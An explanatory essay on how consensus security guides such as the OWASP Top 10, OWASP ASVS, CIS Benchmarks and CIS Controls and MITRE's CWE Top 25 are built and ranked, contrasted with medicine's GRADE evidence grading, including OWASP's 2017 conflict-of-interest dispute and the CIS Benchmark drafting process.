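# Consensus security guides (OWASP lists, CIS Benchmarks) and whether AI safety should copy them

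## What consensus security guides are, and what graded guidelines do differently

A consensus security guide lists threats to computer systems, or measures against them. Practitioners agree on its content without formally rating the evidence behind each item. The two best-known families of guides come from non-profit organisations. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) works mainly on web application security, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS) works on the safe set-up of computers, networks and whole organisations.

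Medicine works differently, at least officially. A panel writing a modern clinical guideline normally collects the studies, states how much it trusts them, and then says how firmly it recommends the treatment. The most common method for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). People who write AI safety guidance can borrow from either tradition, and the two give readers quite different things to act on.

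### OWASP and CIS

OWASP began in 2001. Its foundation, a US charity, gets its money from membership fees, corporate sponsors and conferences, and volunteers lead its projects. The most famous project, the OWASP Top 10, lists the ten most serious risks to web applications. It first appeared in 2003, and NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) counts eight editions, one every three to four years. The latest has five lead authors, who thank twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) for test data on more than 2.8 million applications. Some of the donors, including Veracode and Semgrep, sell tools that look for the flaws on the list. This is a potential conflict of interest, though hardly a sinister one, since few others hold data of this kind.

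CIS dates from 2000. It says the industry then lacked prescriptive advice on hardening, which means changing a product's settings so that an attacker finds fewer openings. It responded with the CIS Benchmarks, which now include more than 100 guides to products from over 25 vendor families. More than 12,000 professionals take part in the communities that review them. Anyone may download the PDFs free for non-commercial use. CIS earns money from products that make the guides easier to apply. Members get spreadsheet and machine-readable versions and the full edition of CIS-CAT, a scanner that compares a computer's settings with the rules. CIS also offers ready-hardened system images through the big cloud marketplaces. Its threat-sharing centre for US state and local governments, the MS-ISAC, switched to paid membership in June 2025.

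The other main CIS product is the CIS Controls. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (Groš, 2019) traces them to a proposal that CIS and the SANS Institute, a security training company, took to the US National Security Agency for a shortened list of measures that would stop most known attacks. The US government had an earlier list, but had made it for its own use and did not release it. The first public version of the Controls came out in 2009. SANS first owned them, as the 20 critical security controls, then handed them to the Council on Cyber Security, and CIS took them over in 2015.

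Its founders thought there was so much advice on protecting computers that it did harm, a condition CIS named the "fog of more", and that a single short list would cut through it. Groš doubts that too much advice is the problem. He argues that anyone who cannot tell important advice from unimportant advice is not a competent security professional, and that a simple list is a poor substitute for teaching people how to judge. This seems hard on small organisations that employ no security professional, and Groš grants that a few of them might benefit from a list.

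His other, deeper objection is that the drafters of the CIS Controls have already assessed the risks and picked the controls on the organisation's behalf. With ISO 27001 or the draft catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute, an organisation first assesses its own risks and then picks the controls it needs. ISO 27001, an international standard, had 114 controls in its appendix when he wrote, and the NIST draft had 294. CIS warned readers that its list does not fit every organisation and that they must still work out what is critical to them. Groš thinks this defeats much of the purpose of a ready-made list. He also found no public record of how the drafters made their choices.

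In the March 2025 edition of the Controls, CIS (2025) describes its early method as gathering experts who "shared and argued until we reached an agreement", and concedes that the result still rests on the judgment of a fairly small group. CIS says it has since brought in more data, including findings from a large annual study of breaches.

### One flaw in four documents

OWASP and CIS publish four kinds of consensus guide, which are easiest to tell apart by following a single flaw through all of them. Suppose somebody installs a server and leaves the factory password in place. Lists of such passwords are easy to find on the web, and so are tools that try them automatically. CERT NZ's *Default credentials*, advice from New Zealand's computer emergency team, recommends that an organisation fix this by identifying every method of logging in to its hardware and software, checking that no default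 remains, and storing the new passwords where only the people who need them have access.

The OWASP Top 10 is a short ranked list of risks, meant to raise awareness of them. Default passwords fall under the second entry, Security Misconfiguration. myctrl.tools' *A02 Security Misconfiguration*, a copy of the 2025 text, includes unchanged default accounts and passwords among the signs of a vulnerable application, in the same words as OWASP's *A05:2021* (2021). In an accompanying example, someone leaves a sample application on a live server, its administration console still has the original account, and an attacker logs in and takes over. The general advice is to build a repeatable hardening process, install nothing unused, and check the settings automatically or, failing that, by hand at least once a year. A developer learns that the problem exists and roughly what habit prevents it, but not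 which setting to change.

The same flaw also appears in the seventh entry, Authentication Failures. In the copy hosted by myctrl.tools, that entry covers applications that accept "admin" as both username and password. OWASP acknowledges that some overlap among ten categories of software risk is unavoidable.

A CIS Benchmark is a rule-by-rule guide to the secure settings of one product, and is unrelated to the benchmarks used to measure AI systems. One rule in an older CIS Benchmark for firewalls tells administrators to delete known default accounts. Its rationale lists the usual names, such as "root", "admin" and "cisco", because an attacker who finds one of these accounts only has to guess the password. Tenable, which makes scanning software, reproduces the rule in *Ensure known default accounts do not exist*, but has since retired its check for it.

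Every Benchmark rule has the same parts, which CIS illustrates with a rule from the Windows 11 Benchmark that sets the minimum password length at fourteen characters. The description explains the setting. The rationale lists the attacks it hinders, here guessing common words and trying every combination. The impact statement warns that people who must use very long passwords may write them down, lose them, mistype them, lock themselves out and call the help desk. The audit step gives the menu path for checking the value, and the remediation step gives the path for setting it.

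Most Benchmarks also sort their rules into profiles. CIS intends Level 1 for quick adoption without much loss of performance or convenience. Level 2 is for places where security comes first, and applying it carelessly can do damage. A third profile covers the US Defense Department's configuration rules. Some Benchmarks run to over 1,000 pages, which helps explain why people pay for the scanner.

The CIS Controls are a list of protective measures for a whole organisation. Version 8.1 has eighteen controls, each divided into safeguards. Safeguard 4.7 covers default accounts on everything the organisation owns, whatever the make, and CIS suggests disabling them or making them unusable. It belongs to all three implementation groups, the tiers CIS uses to match safeguards to an organisation's size and risk, so even the smallest firm should follow it. An earlier version, whose wording is preserved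 in Tenable's *4.2*, covered only changing every default password before putting a new device into use.

CIS refers readers of the Controls to guides such as its own Benchmarks for the exact configuration steps. The Controls add the management around the fix. In *4.7*, CIS's assessment notes for this safeguard, the assessor starts from the organisation's inventory of authorised software and identifies each product that contains default accounts. A firm with no such inventory cannot begin the check, and a Benchmark applied product by product would miss a forgotten machine.

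Each requirement in OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is worded so that a tester can determine whether an application meets it. In an old edition, for example, OWASP's *2.19 No default passwords* requires the tester to verify that the application's framework and components use no default passwords. Edition 4.0.3 splits this into two requirements. The one in Cornucopia's *Credential Recovery* covers accounts with names such as "root", "admin" or "sa", and applies at all three of the standard's levels. The one in Cornucopia's *Service Authentication* covers accounts that programs use to log in to one another, and applies only from Level 2 up. A Level 1 claim under that edition therefore doesn't cover a program that logs in to a database with the default login.

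The standard first appeared in 2008, and arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates version 5.0.0 to May 2025. Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* puts it at about 350 requirements in 17 categories. Because the numbering changes between editions, OWASP asks writers to cite a requirement together with its version, which matters when a contract refers to a requirement by number. *What's new in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) lists procurement, training and automated tests among the standard's uses. It also reports that the new edition replaces architectural requirements with properties of the finished product.

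### Weakness types, vulnerability records and severity scores

Authors of all these documents lean on three shared reference systems, and people who are new to the field often confuse them.

A weakness type, or CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), is an entry in a public catalogue of kinds of software and hardware flaw, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. MITRE added an entry for factory passwords, *CWE-1393*, only in October 2022. The entry defines the flaw in one sentence, as a product's use of default passwords for potentially critical functions, and then sets out remedies. When OWASP prepared its 2025 Top 10, it counted 968 weakness types in the catalogue and grouped 248 of them under its ten headings.

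The grouping matters because OWASP counts flaws by weakness type, although its full ranking method is more involved. Default passwords show an oddity in that method. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A07:2025* lists CWE-1393, the weakness type for default passwords, among those OWASP cited for Authentication Failures, the seventh entry. MITRE's record for the second entry, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A02:2025*, does not list it. A tester who files a default password under CWE-1393 therefore adds to the seventh entry's tally, although OWASP also describes the flaw under the second. MITRE notes that OWASP's mappings include some very broad entries that it discourages using for this purpose, and says it will work with OWASP to improve the mappings.

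A vulnerability record, or CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), is a public record of one specific flaw in one product. For example, File Browser, a program for managing files through a web page, gave the first administrator of each new installation the password "admin". GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes this flaw, which belongs to the weakness type "default passwords". Analysts attach weakness types to vulnerability records so that anyone can count how often each kind of flaw turns up. For its 2025 list, OWASP used about 175,000 records with a weakness type attached, up from 125,000 four years earlier.

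A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, combining how easily an attacker can exploit it with how much harm follows. The basic score does not estimate how likely anyone is to try. The formula has changed, so a score is hard to interpret without its version. OWASP estimates that moving from version 2 to version 3 raised the impact part by almost 1.5 points on average and lowered the exploitability part by nearly 0.5 points. The two parts are hard to extract from version 4 scores, so OWASP stayed with the older versions.

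### How medicine grades its evidence

None of these three systems measures how well a protective measure works. Medical guideline panels start from that question, and most of them, including the World Health Organization's, now use the method of the GRADE Working Group, which began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of methodologists and guideline writers.

The panel first picks the outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, stroke or serious side effects. It then rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, where researchers only watch what happens to people who did or did not get the treatment, usually starts at low.

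Five things can then lower the rating:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias);
- results that disagree with no good explanation (inconsistency);
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones in question (indirectness);
- too few patients or events to pin the effect down (imprecision);
- signs that unwelcome results never reached print (publication bias).

Three things can raise the rating, mostly for observational studies: a very large effect, a dose-response pattern (more of the treatment brings more of the effect), or a known distortion that should have hidden the effect but did not. The overall rating is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes the panel considers critical.

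The panel then chooses between two strengths of recommendation, strong and conditional (called "weak" in older guidelines). A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, or nearly all would refuse it. A conditional one means that many reasonable people would choose otherwise. Strength doesn't depend on certainty alone. A panel may be sure that a treatment has a small benefit and still recommend it only conditionally, because some patients will decide the benefit isn't worth the trouble. Strong recommendations based on poor evidence should be rare, but they can make sense when a patient will otherwise die.

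GRADE also lets a panel issue a recommendation without a grade, called a good practice statement, when the advice is necessary and clear, the net benefit is plainly large, and searching for studies would waste time. A common test is whether the opposite advice would sound absurd. The Working Group tells panels to use these statements sparingly, because experts tend to find their own habits self-evident.

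Of the two password rules, only "Replace the factory password" would pass as a good practice statement, since nobody could seriously advise leaving it alone. The fourteen-character minimum would not pass, because long passwords have drawbacks that CIS itself describes, twelve characters is a sensible alternative, and CIS's own Safeguard 5.2 accepts eight where users also confirm their identity by a second method. CIS explains its reasoning as well as the drawbacks, which is more than many rulebooks do, but it doesn't indicate how sure anyone is that fourteen is better than twelve. A GRADE panel would have to look for studies. It might find few, and end up with a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. That would annoy an auditor, but it would probably be useful to an administrator who has to justify the extra help-desk calls.

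The difference is still one of degree. Medicine has plenty of lists that rest on expert agreement. In the Choosing Wisely campaign, which the ABIM Foundation launched in the United States in 2012, specialist societies each named a handful of tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question, and largely decided for themselves how to choose them. GRADE also involves judgment, since two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a set of trials is imprecise enough to lower the certainty rating by a level. But it requires them to record each reduction and the reason for it, so that others can dispute it.

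Security has something like a partial grading system in MITRE's entry for default passwords, which labels each remedy by effectiveness. Banning passwords that are the same in every installation is rated "High", as is forcing the administrator to choose a new one during installation. Leaving administrators to make the change themselves is rated "Moderate", and a warning in the manual is rated "Limited". The ordering is plausible, but it is awkward for the CIS documents, because their readers mostly run products that other people designed and so can often do no better than "Moderate". The entry also gives no criteria or measurements for the labels, so a reader who disagrees with one has nothing to check it against.

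## How to rank risks into a top ten

The first OWASP Top 10 had no more measurement behind it than MITRE's effectiveness labels. Jeff Williams, who created the list, calls that edition "just anecdotal" in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7* (2017). OWASP has since adopted a proper procedure. It collects test results, works out how common each flaw is, sorts the flaws into categories, adds severity scores, and keeps two of the ten places for the winners of a vote. Most of these steps are sensible, but together they do not settle the order of the list, and anyone planning to copy the method should know how far the data determines the ranking.

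### Counting the flaws

For the 2025 edition, OWASP asked organisations that test web applications how many applications they had tested in each year since 2021, and how many of those had at least one instance of each weakness type. Dividing the second number by the first gives the incidence rate. If a firm tested 1,000 applications and found SQL injection (a way of slipping commands into a database query) in 40 of them, the rate is 4%.

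OWASP counts each of those 40 applications once, whether it had four instances of the flaw or 4,000. A human tester who finds the same mistake on every page of a site tends to write it up once, while an automated scanner reports every page separately. A count of instances would therefore depend as much on who did the testing as on the software. The drawback of counting applications is that one with a single forgotten flaw counts as much as one with thousands. That seems acceptable for a list meant to show developers what to learn about, though it would be a poor way to estimate how much repair work is needed.

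OWASP let contributors report any weakness type. The 2025 data cover 589 types, up from almost 400 in 2021 and about 30 in 2017. This is an improvement, because a short list of permitted answers would mostly have confirmed the old categories.

The sample of over 2.8 million applications is large but not random. Most of the named donors are security vendors, so an application usually enters the data because somebody ran a donor's product on it or hired the donor's testers. A flaw that the donors' tools cannot detect also has a low rate in the data, however common it is. A GRADE panel would probably mark such evidence down for indirectness, since the applications tested may differ from the ones a reader has to protect.

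### Sorting them into categories

OWASP spent several months sorting weakness types into groups and says it could have continued. It grouped them by root cause, such as a misconfiguration, wherever possible, rather than by symptom, such as exposed data, because a developer can act on a cause. It capped each category at 40 weakness types. Broken Access Control, which covers users accessing things they should not, has 40, while two categories have only five each.

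People have asked OWASP for a simpler list of ten single weakness types, and it gives two reasons for refusing. Some weakness types do not exist in some programming languages, so part of the list would be useless to many teams. Testers also often file the same flaw under different types, so a single type would cover only part of the problem.

These groupings feed back into the numbers, as the score tables below make clear.

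### Adding severity

Test results show how common a flaw is but not how much harm it does. To estimate harm, OWASP extracted nearly 220,000 public vulnerability records and separately averaged the exploitability and impact parts of their CVSS scores for each weakness type.

Some records have only a CVSS version 2 score, so OWASP combined the averages from versions 2 and 3. It weighted the version 3 average by the share of records that had a version 3 score, and the version 2 average by the share that did not. For example, if a weakness type has 100 records, of which 80 have version 3 exploit scores averaging 7.0 and 20 have only version 2 scores averaging 9.0, the combined average is 0.8 × 7.0 + 0.2 × 9.0 = 7.4.

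Earlier editions relied more on opinion here. OWASP (2017) combined prevalence data with what it called consensus estimates of exploitability, detectability and impact, each on a scale from 1 to 3. Averages from vulnerability records are easier to check, but those records usually concern products that many people install, whereas the tested applications include a lot of software that companies wrote for themselves. OWASP therefore has to assume that a flaw is about as dangerous in one kind of software as in the other.

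### Two places by vote

OWASP picks eight of the ten categories from the data and leaves two to a survey of practitioners, arguing that examining the data is "essentially looking into the past". After someone discovers a new kind of flaw, someone has to devise a test for it, tool makers have to build the test into their products, and the products have to run on a large number of applications. It may take years to get a reliable estimate of how common the flaw is.

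Some flaws may never produce good data. The clearest example is the ninth entry, Security Logging and Alerting Failures, because a tester can attack an application from outside without learning whether anyone at the company reads the logs. Respondents have now voted this category onto the list in three consecutive editions.

The other category that OWASP credits to the survey is Software Supply Chain Failures, which covers flaws and sabotage in code that a developer gets from somebody else. According to Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, half of the respondents ranked it first. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* puts the number of respondents at 221, so about 110 people made it their first choice. OWASP's examples of such failures include the SolarWinds attack, which reached about 18,000 organisations through a compromised update,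 and a worm that spread through more than 500 packages in a public code library in 2025.

A vote is a reasonable remedy for data that arrive late, but it introduces a different bias. Practitioners read the same news, and a spectacular attack is easier to remember than a dull, common mistake. With 221 respondents, the opinions of a few dozen people can also move an entry. OWASP is open about this and describes its method as "data-informed, but not blindly data-driven". It also added a note on AI-generated code, though lead author Tanya Janca acknowledged that it had no supporting data.

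The public can then object. SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025) describes a near-final draft that was open for comment until 20 November 2025, two weeks after its publication.

### Whether an outsider could reproduce the order

OWASP publishes a table of scores with each category. The figures below come from a January 2026 blog post that summarises OWASP's category pages. The post leaves out the severity averages for Authentication Failures. It also leaves out the average rate for Injection, but this can be calculated from its other figures.

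| Rank and category | Weakness types | Average incidence rate | Highest incidence rate | Average exploit score | Average impact score | Vulnerability records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broken Access Control | 40 | 3.74% | 20.15% | 7.04 | 3.84 | 32,654 |
| 2. Security Misconfiguration | 16 | 3.00% | 27.70% | 7.96 | 3.97 | 1,375 |
| 3. Software Supply Chain Failures | 5 or 6 | 5.19% or 5.72% | 9.56% | 8.17 | 5.23 | 11 |
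| 4. Cryptographic Failures | 32 | 3.80% | 13.77% | 7.23 | 3.90 | 2,185 |
| 5. Injection | 37 | about 3.1% | 13.77% | 7.15 | 4.32 | 62,445 |
| 6. Insecure Design | 39 | 1.86% | 22.18% | 6.96 | 4.05 | 7,647 |
| 7. Authentication Failures | 36 | 2.92% | 15.80% | – | – | 7,147 |
| 8. Software or Data Integrity Failures | 14 | 2.75% | 8.98% | 7.11 | 4.79 | 3,331 |
| 9. Security Logging and Alerting Failures | 5 | 3.91% | 11.33% | 7.19 | 2.65 | 723 |
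| 10. Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | 24 | 2.95% | 20.67% | 7.11 | 3.81 | 3,416 |

OWASP's average incidence rate is almost certainly an average over weakness types. For Broken Access Control, this means that each of the category's 40 weakness types turned up, on average, in 3.74% of the applications tested for it. OWASP's introduction to the list instead describes the figure, there rounded to 3.73%, as the average share of applications with one or more of the 40 types. But the per-type reading roughly reproduces OWASP's published totals. Multiplying 40 weakness types by 2.8 million applications, by the average share of applications tested for each type (42.93%), and by the 3.74% rate gives 1.80 million, close to OWASP's total of 1.84 million "occurrences" for the category. The same calculation for Security Misconfiguration gives 704,000, against a published 719,000. The share of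 applications with at least one access control weakness is probably a good deal higher than 3.74%.

The share of applications with access control flaws cannot be 100%, as the blog post says, because 1.84 million occurrences could cover at most two thirds of 2.8 million applications, even if no application had more than one. Perhaps every application was tested for these flaws, and this was later misreported as every application having them.

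Averaging over weakness types also makes a category's rate depend on how the drafters group those types. A hypothetical category with two weakness types, one found in 10% of applications and the other in 1%, has an average rate of 5.5%. If the drafters add eight obscure types, each found in 0.5% of applications, the average drops to 1.5%, although no application has become safer. This may partly explain why the two categories with the fewest weakness types, supply chain and logging, have the highest average rates in the table.

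The fourth entry, Cryptographic Failures, covers missing or weak encryption. Its rate of 3.80% is higher than that of Broken Access Control, which ranks first, and well above the 3.00% for Security Misconfiguration, which ranks second. Severity does not explain why Broken Access Control ranks higher, because Cryptographic Failures also has the higher exploit score (7.23 against 7.04) and impact score (3.90 against 3.84). Any formula that uses only these three averages, and in which a higher figure means a higher risk, would put Cryptographic Failures above Broken Access Control, but OWASP put it three places below.

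The comparison between Security Misconfiguration and Cryptographic Failures is less clear-cut, because Security Misconfiguration has slightly higher severity scores. Multiplying the three averages gives about 107 for Cryptographic Failures, 101 for Broken Access Control and 95 for Security Misconfiguration, so Cryptographic Failures comes out highest even though OWASP ranks it lowest of the three. Software or Data Integrity Failures scores higher than Insecure Design on all three averages but ranks two places lower.

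Something else must therefore affect the ranking. It could be the highest rate for any one weakness type, since Security Misconfiguration leads the table on that measure, or the number of vulnerability records, or the lead authors' judgment. No single column sorts the eight data-driven categories into OWASP's order. The introduction mentions a "risk equation" but doesn't write it out or give any other formula for combining the columns.

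Software Supply Chain Failures has the fewest occurrences of any category, about 215,000, which OWASP attributes to the difficulty of testing for it. Yet it has the highest score on all three averages and would rank first on those alone, so OWASP's explanation that the survey got it onto the list is incomplete. The averages are also shaky, because testers checked only about 27% of applications for a typical weakness type in this category, and its severity scores, the highest on the list, are based on only eleven vulnerability records. It is hard to say whether third place is right, and OWASP does not explain how it converts votes into a position.

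The sources also have smaller inconsistencies. The blog post gives two different average rates for the supply chain category and lists six weakness types there, while OWASP's introduction lists five. One of the six is the 2017 list's own entry for components with known vulnerabilities. MITRE treats such entries as headings, not flaws, and its *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A03:2025* prohibits analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under the 2025 heading. OWASP also gives 6.0 as the maximum exploit score under CVSS version 3, but every exploit average in the table is higher, so it probably converted the scores to a common scale.

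An outsider can partly check the rates using these tables and OWASP's introduction, but cannot reproduce the order. This doesn't show that the order is wrong, and access control may well deserve first place. But a reader who disagrees cannot tell which step to dispute. OWASP could fix that by publishing its formula or by stating where it relied on judgment.

### MITRE's formula

MITRE also ranks software flaws every year, in a list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types, and it does publish the algebra. The 2025 edition uses 39,080 vulnerability records from June 2024 to June 2025. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the calculation has three steps:

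- Frequency = (number of records with this weakness type − the lowest number for any type) ÷ (the highest number for any type − the lowest)
- Severity = (average CVSS score of those records − the lowest CVSS value in the data) ÷ (the highest CVSS value − the lowest)
- Score = Frequency × Severity × 100

MITRE scores each weakness type by multiplying its frequency by its severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A catastrophic flaw that developers rarely introduce therefore ranks low, as does a common but harmless one. MITRE intends this because it sees no reason to highlight a mistake that developers are not making.

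The weakness type CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records in the 2025 data. Suppose, for illustration, that its average CVSS score was 8.0, that CVSS values in the data ran from 2.0 to 10.0, and that the rarest weakness type had one record and the most common had 7,001. Its frequency is then (219 − 1) ÷ (7,001 − 1), or 0.031, and its severity is (8.0 − 2.0) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0), or 0.75. Multiplying the two and scaling to 100 gives a score of about 2.3.

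The 219 is a real count, but it depends on how MITRE assigns records to weakness types. Until 2025, MITRE converted every record to a simplified set of 130 weakness types before counting, which moved many records from a narrow type to the broader type above it. In 2025 it counted the labels as they stood. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that CWE-269 would have had 633 records if all its narrower types had still been counted under it, and would probably have kept its place on the list. With 633 records and the same invented inputs, its score is about 6.8, so the change in counting alone cut the score by almost two thirds.

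MITRE also has to clean the labels before it can count them. Its software flagged 9,468 records with vague or doubtful labels, about a quarter of the total. MITRE sent these back to the 281 organisations that had published them and received answers on 2,459. One organisation that published a very large number of records had often given a record both a narrow label and the broader one above it. This distorted the count considerably, so MITRE removed the broader labels. For the first time, it also used a language model to suggest more precise labels, which human reviewers could reject.

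MITRE's list also involves judgment, mostly in the labelling, where MITRE describes it with numbers. Very little judgment enters after the scores are calculated. Anyone with the public records and some patience could get close to the published order.

MITRE is also franker than most list makers about how little separates neighbouring ranks. It applies the same formula to a much smaller set of flaws, those that attackers are known to have used. In MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026), that set has 182 records, and MITRE warns that after rank 10 a difference of one record can change the order. The weakness type in eleventh place had only four records, so MITRE stopped at ten. The warning applies less to the main list, which has over two hundred times as many records, but it would apply to almost any new field that ranked its risks by counting incidents.

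The two lists also disagree because MITRE counts vulnerability records, which favours flaws that people often report, while OWASP counts applications and uses the records only for severity. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, tops MITRE's list. OWASP includes it in Injection, its fifth-ranked category, and notes that it is frequent but usually has a low impact. Cross-site scripting accounts for more than 30,000 of the 62,445 vulnerability records in that category.

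### The 2017 dispute

OWASP is open about its data and its survey partly because of a dispute over the 2017 edition. The project asked for data in May 2016 and published a draft in April 2017. The draft added an entry on unprotected APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate, and another, in seventh place, called "Insufficient Attack Protection", which caused most of the dispute.

Every other entry named a flaw that a developer might put into an application, but this one described most applications' inability to notice an attack in progress and respond to it. Several companies sold a product that does this, called runtime application self-protection (RASP), which works inside a running application and blocks attacks as they arrive. One of them was Contrast Security, whose co-founder and chief technology officer, Jeff Williams, had created the Top 10. He had started the project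 with Dave Wichers, who was leading it when this entry appeared.

The list had become what OWASP calls the "de facto application security standard", even though OWASP recommends the ASVS to organisations that need a true standard. A new entry could therefore send a lot of money to whoever sold the remedy.

Williams replied that the project was open, with a public call for data and a comment period, and that very few people ever did the work. The list had always drawn on expert opinion to get ahead of the data, he wrote. It added cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending an unintended request, in 2007, and the use of libraries with known vulnerabilities in 2013. Critics made similar accusations in 2013 about Aspect, another company linked to the project. He admitted that Contrast gained when people knew more about application security, but said it gained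 far more from older entries such as SQL injection. He defended the entry itself by asking whether the lack of a defence isn't also a vulnerability, and argued that the existence of more than twenty RASP vendors might indicate a real problem.

The precedents are his best argument. The 2013 entry has grown into the supply chain category that now ranks third, so OWASP did anticipate that risk. The comparison with the older entries is weaker, because profits from SQL injection have no bearing on how much Contrast would gain from the new entry. The existence of twenty vendors shows that investors expect a market, which is a reason for more caution about conflicts of interest.

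In a May 2017 blog post, the OWASP employee who oversaw the foundation's projects more or less took his side, calling the draft the most open release to date. OWASP (2017) had published the draft for comment, accepted data from anyone, and put the data on the web. The employee had seen no violation of OWASP's rules and asked anyone who disagreed to submit a specific complaint. He also pointed out that every edition has "perceived winners and losers" among vendors.

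This defence addresses the charge of secrecy, but does little about the more important charge that selling RASP influenced the authors' choice. They included the disputed entry because of their view of where the field should go. The published data lets readers see that the entry wasn't based on it, but can't show that the authors would have chosen the same entry if none of them had sold RASP.

The most interesting objection came from Waratek (2017), a competitor that also sold RASP. It admitted that it could presumably benefit from the entry but wanted it removed. It argued that the Top 10 is a list of known risks, that the absence of a product is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, and that the idea would fit better in another OWASP list, such as the one of security controls. It added that even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility, and that vendors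 should supply data and insight but not lead a project from which they appear to benefit. Waratek may also have disliked seeing a rival's founder define the market, but its objection deserves some weight because the entry would have helped sell its own product.

OWASP had planned to finish the list in July or August. Wichers arranged working sessions on it at an OWASP meeting in London in June, and the final version came out in November. OWASP dropped "Insufficient Attack Protection" and the entry on unprotected APIs, and replaced them with two forward-looking entries chosen by a survey of more than 500 people. One was insecure deserialization, in which a program rebuilds data sent by an attacker without checking it. The other was insufficient logging and monitoring. Like "Insufficient Attack Protection", it concerns noticing attacks, but it describes a failing rather than a class of product.

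The leadership changed as well. Andrew van der Stock, Brian Glas, Neil Smithline and Torsten Gigler signed the final edition and thanked Williams and Wichers as the founding leaders. Glas had written two blog posts analysing the data behind the draft, and OWASP's staff had singled them out for praise. All four are still lead authors of the 2025 list.

The new team also issued another call for data and published everything it received, with the contributors' names, which OWASP says it had never done in full before. It counted more than 40 submissions covering over 100,000 applications. *2017 OWASP Top 10 Final Release is out, what's new?* (Paganini, 2017) gives 23 contributors and more than 114,000 applications, perhaps because not every submission was usable. Williams had cited cross-site request forgery as a precedent, calling it "still a top ten item supported by tons of data". But the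 new team found it in only about 5% of applications, because many development frameworks now include a defence against it, and dropped it from the list.

The release notes compare the final list with the 2013 edition and do not mention the disputed entry, so the main evidence that the dispute led to the reforms is their timing. That evidence is fairly strong, because before the dispute the authors chose the entries that the data could not support, and every edition since has used a survey to choose them. Contrast Security still takes part as one of the twelve named data donors for the 2025 list, the role Waratek thought proper for a vendor.

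## How to write protective rules by consensus

OWASP and MITRE can count flaws before they rank them. The people who write a CIS Benchmark have nothing similar to count, because they have to decide how to configure each of a product's settings, and hundreds may matter. They decide by discussion. CIS organises the discussion well and explains each rule clearly, but it sorts rules mainly by how much trouble they cause and tells readers little about how much protection they provide.

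### From first draft to published Benchmark

The work takes place on CIS WorkBench, a website that CIS built as a home for its volunteer communities. Anyone can register for free and join. CIS describes six steps:

1. CIS and volunteer experts fix the scope of the Benchmark, then write and test working drafts.
2. CIS announces the draft to the community and invites members to review it, test it and comment.
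3. The community's lead from CIS goes through the comments with the experts, and together they adjust the draft.
4. CIS makes a final call for comments, which lasts about two weeks.
5. The lead and the experts deal with the last comments.
6. CIS publishes the Benchmark.

The lead and the experts can also send a revised draft back for more rounds of review. After publication, according to the security vendor CalCom, the community considers public feedback and works it into the Benchmark.

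The volunteers come from companies, governments and universities, and CIS tells recruits that an hour or two a week is enough. Subject experts devise the rules, and one of them may lead a whole document. Technical writers edit the wording. Testers, who often have access to specialised hardware, apply the rules to check that they are correct and do not harm the system. Contributors propose changes through a ticketing system, and only editors, who sign an agreement with CIS, can change the text directly. Volunteers can earn professional education credits, and CIS names the main contributors in the finished document.

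The total of 12,000 members gives little idea of how many people worked on any one Benchmark. CIS has advertised for volunteers for several less fashionable products, including IBM's mainframe operating system, and the Benchmarks for such products may depend on a handful of people. Testers can check that a setting takes effect and breaks nothing, but not whether it reduces break-ins.

CIS also welcomes the makers of the products. They know their software better than anyone, but they also chose the default settings that the Benchmark wants to change. For example, Canonical makes the Linux system Ubuntu, and its *CIS Benchmark on Ubuntu* defends the defaults as a balance between usability, performance and security, while adding that machines dedicated to one job are well placed to benefit from stricter settings. Canonical's Ubuntu Pro subscription includes a tool that applies the CIS rules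 automatically. So Canonical has reason to defend its defaults, but it also stands to gain when customers feel obliged to tighten them.

On its support site, CIS says only that discussion threads continue until the community reaches consensus. It doesn't state what share of the participants must agree, whether silence counts as agreement, or what happens if a respected expert still objects. In practice, the lead and the experts probably settle these questions in the third step, when they read the objections and decide what to do about them, which is closer to an editor consulting widely than to a vote.

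Consensus is a sensible way to write rules for most settings. Many disagreements are about facts, such as whether a setting stops a common program from running, and a tester can settle them in an afternoon. Disagreements about how much inconvenience to accept are harder to settle. The two levels of a Benchmark probably help with these, because a rule that some members find too strict can go into Level 2 instead of being dropped.

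Tickets and threads on WorkBench record the discussion behind a CIS Benchmark, but little of it reaches the published document. A Benchmark's readers cannot tell whether a rule had everyone's support or was barely accepted, while OWASP's readers can learn that about half of the survey's respondents put supply chain failures first.

### What a rule contains

CIS (2024) gives every rule in its Benchmark for Debian 12, another Linux system, the same twelve fields. The Windows rule on fourteen-character passwords has already illustrated five of them: description, rationale, impact statement, audit procedure and remediation procedure. The other seven are easier to follow with Debian rule 1.7.1.

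- The **title** is "Ensure GDM is removed". GDM is the program that shows the graphical login screen. CIS words its titles as a state that the machine is either in or not in.
- The **assessment status** is "Automated", which means that a scanner can decide whether the machine passes. The alternative, "Manual", means that a person has to look.
- The **profile** gives the level. Nobody would miss a graphical login screen on a server in a locked room, while on an office computer its removal would be drastic, and this is the kind of difference that a profile records.
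- The **default value** is the product's setting if nobody changes it. An administrator needs it to judge how big a change the rule requires, and to undo the change if something breaks.
- The **references** are for sources and further reading.
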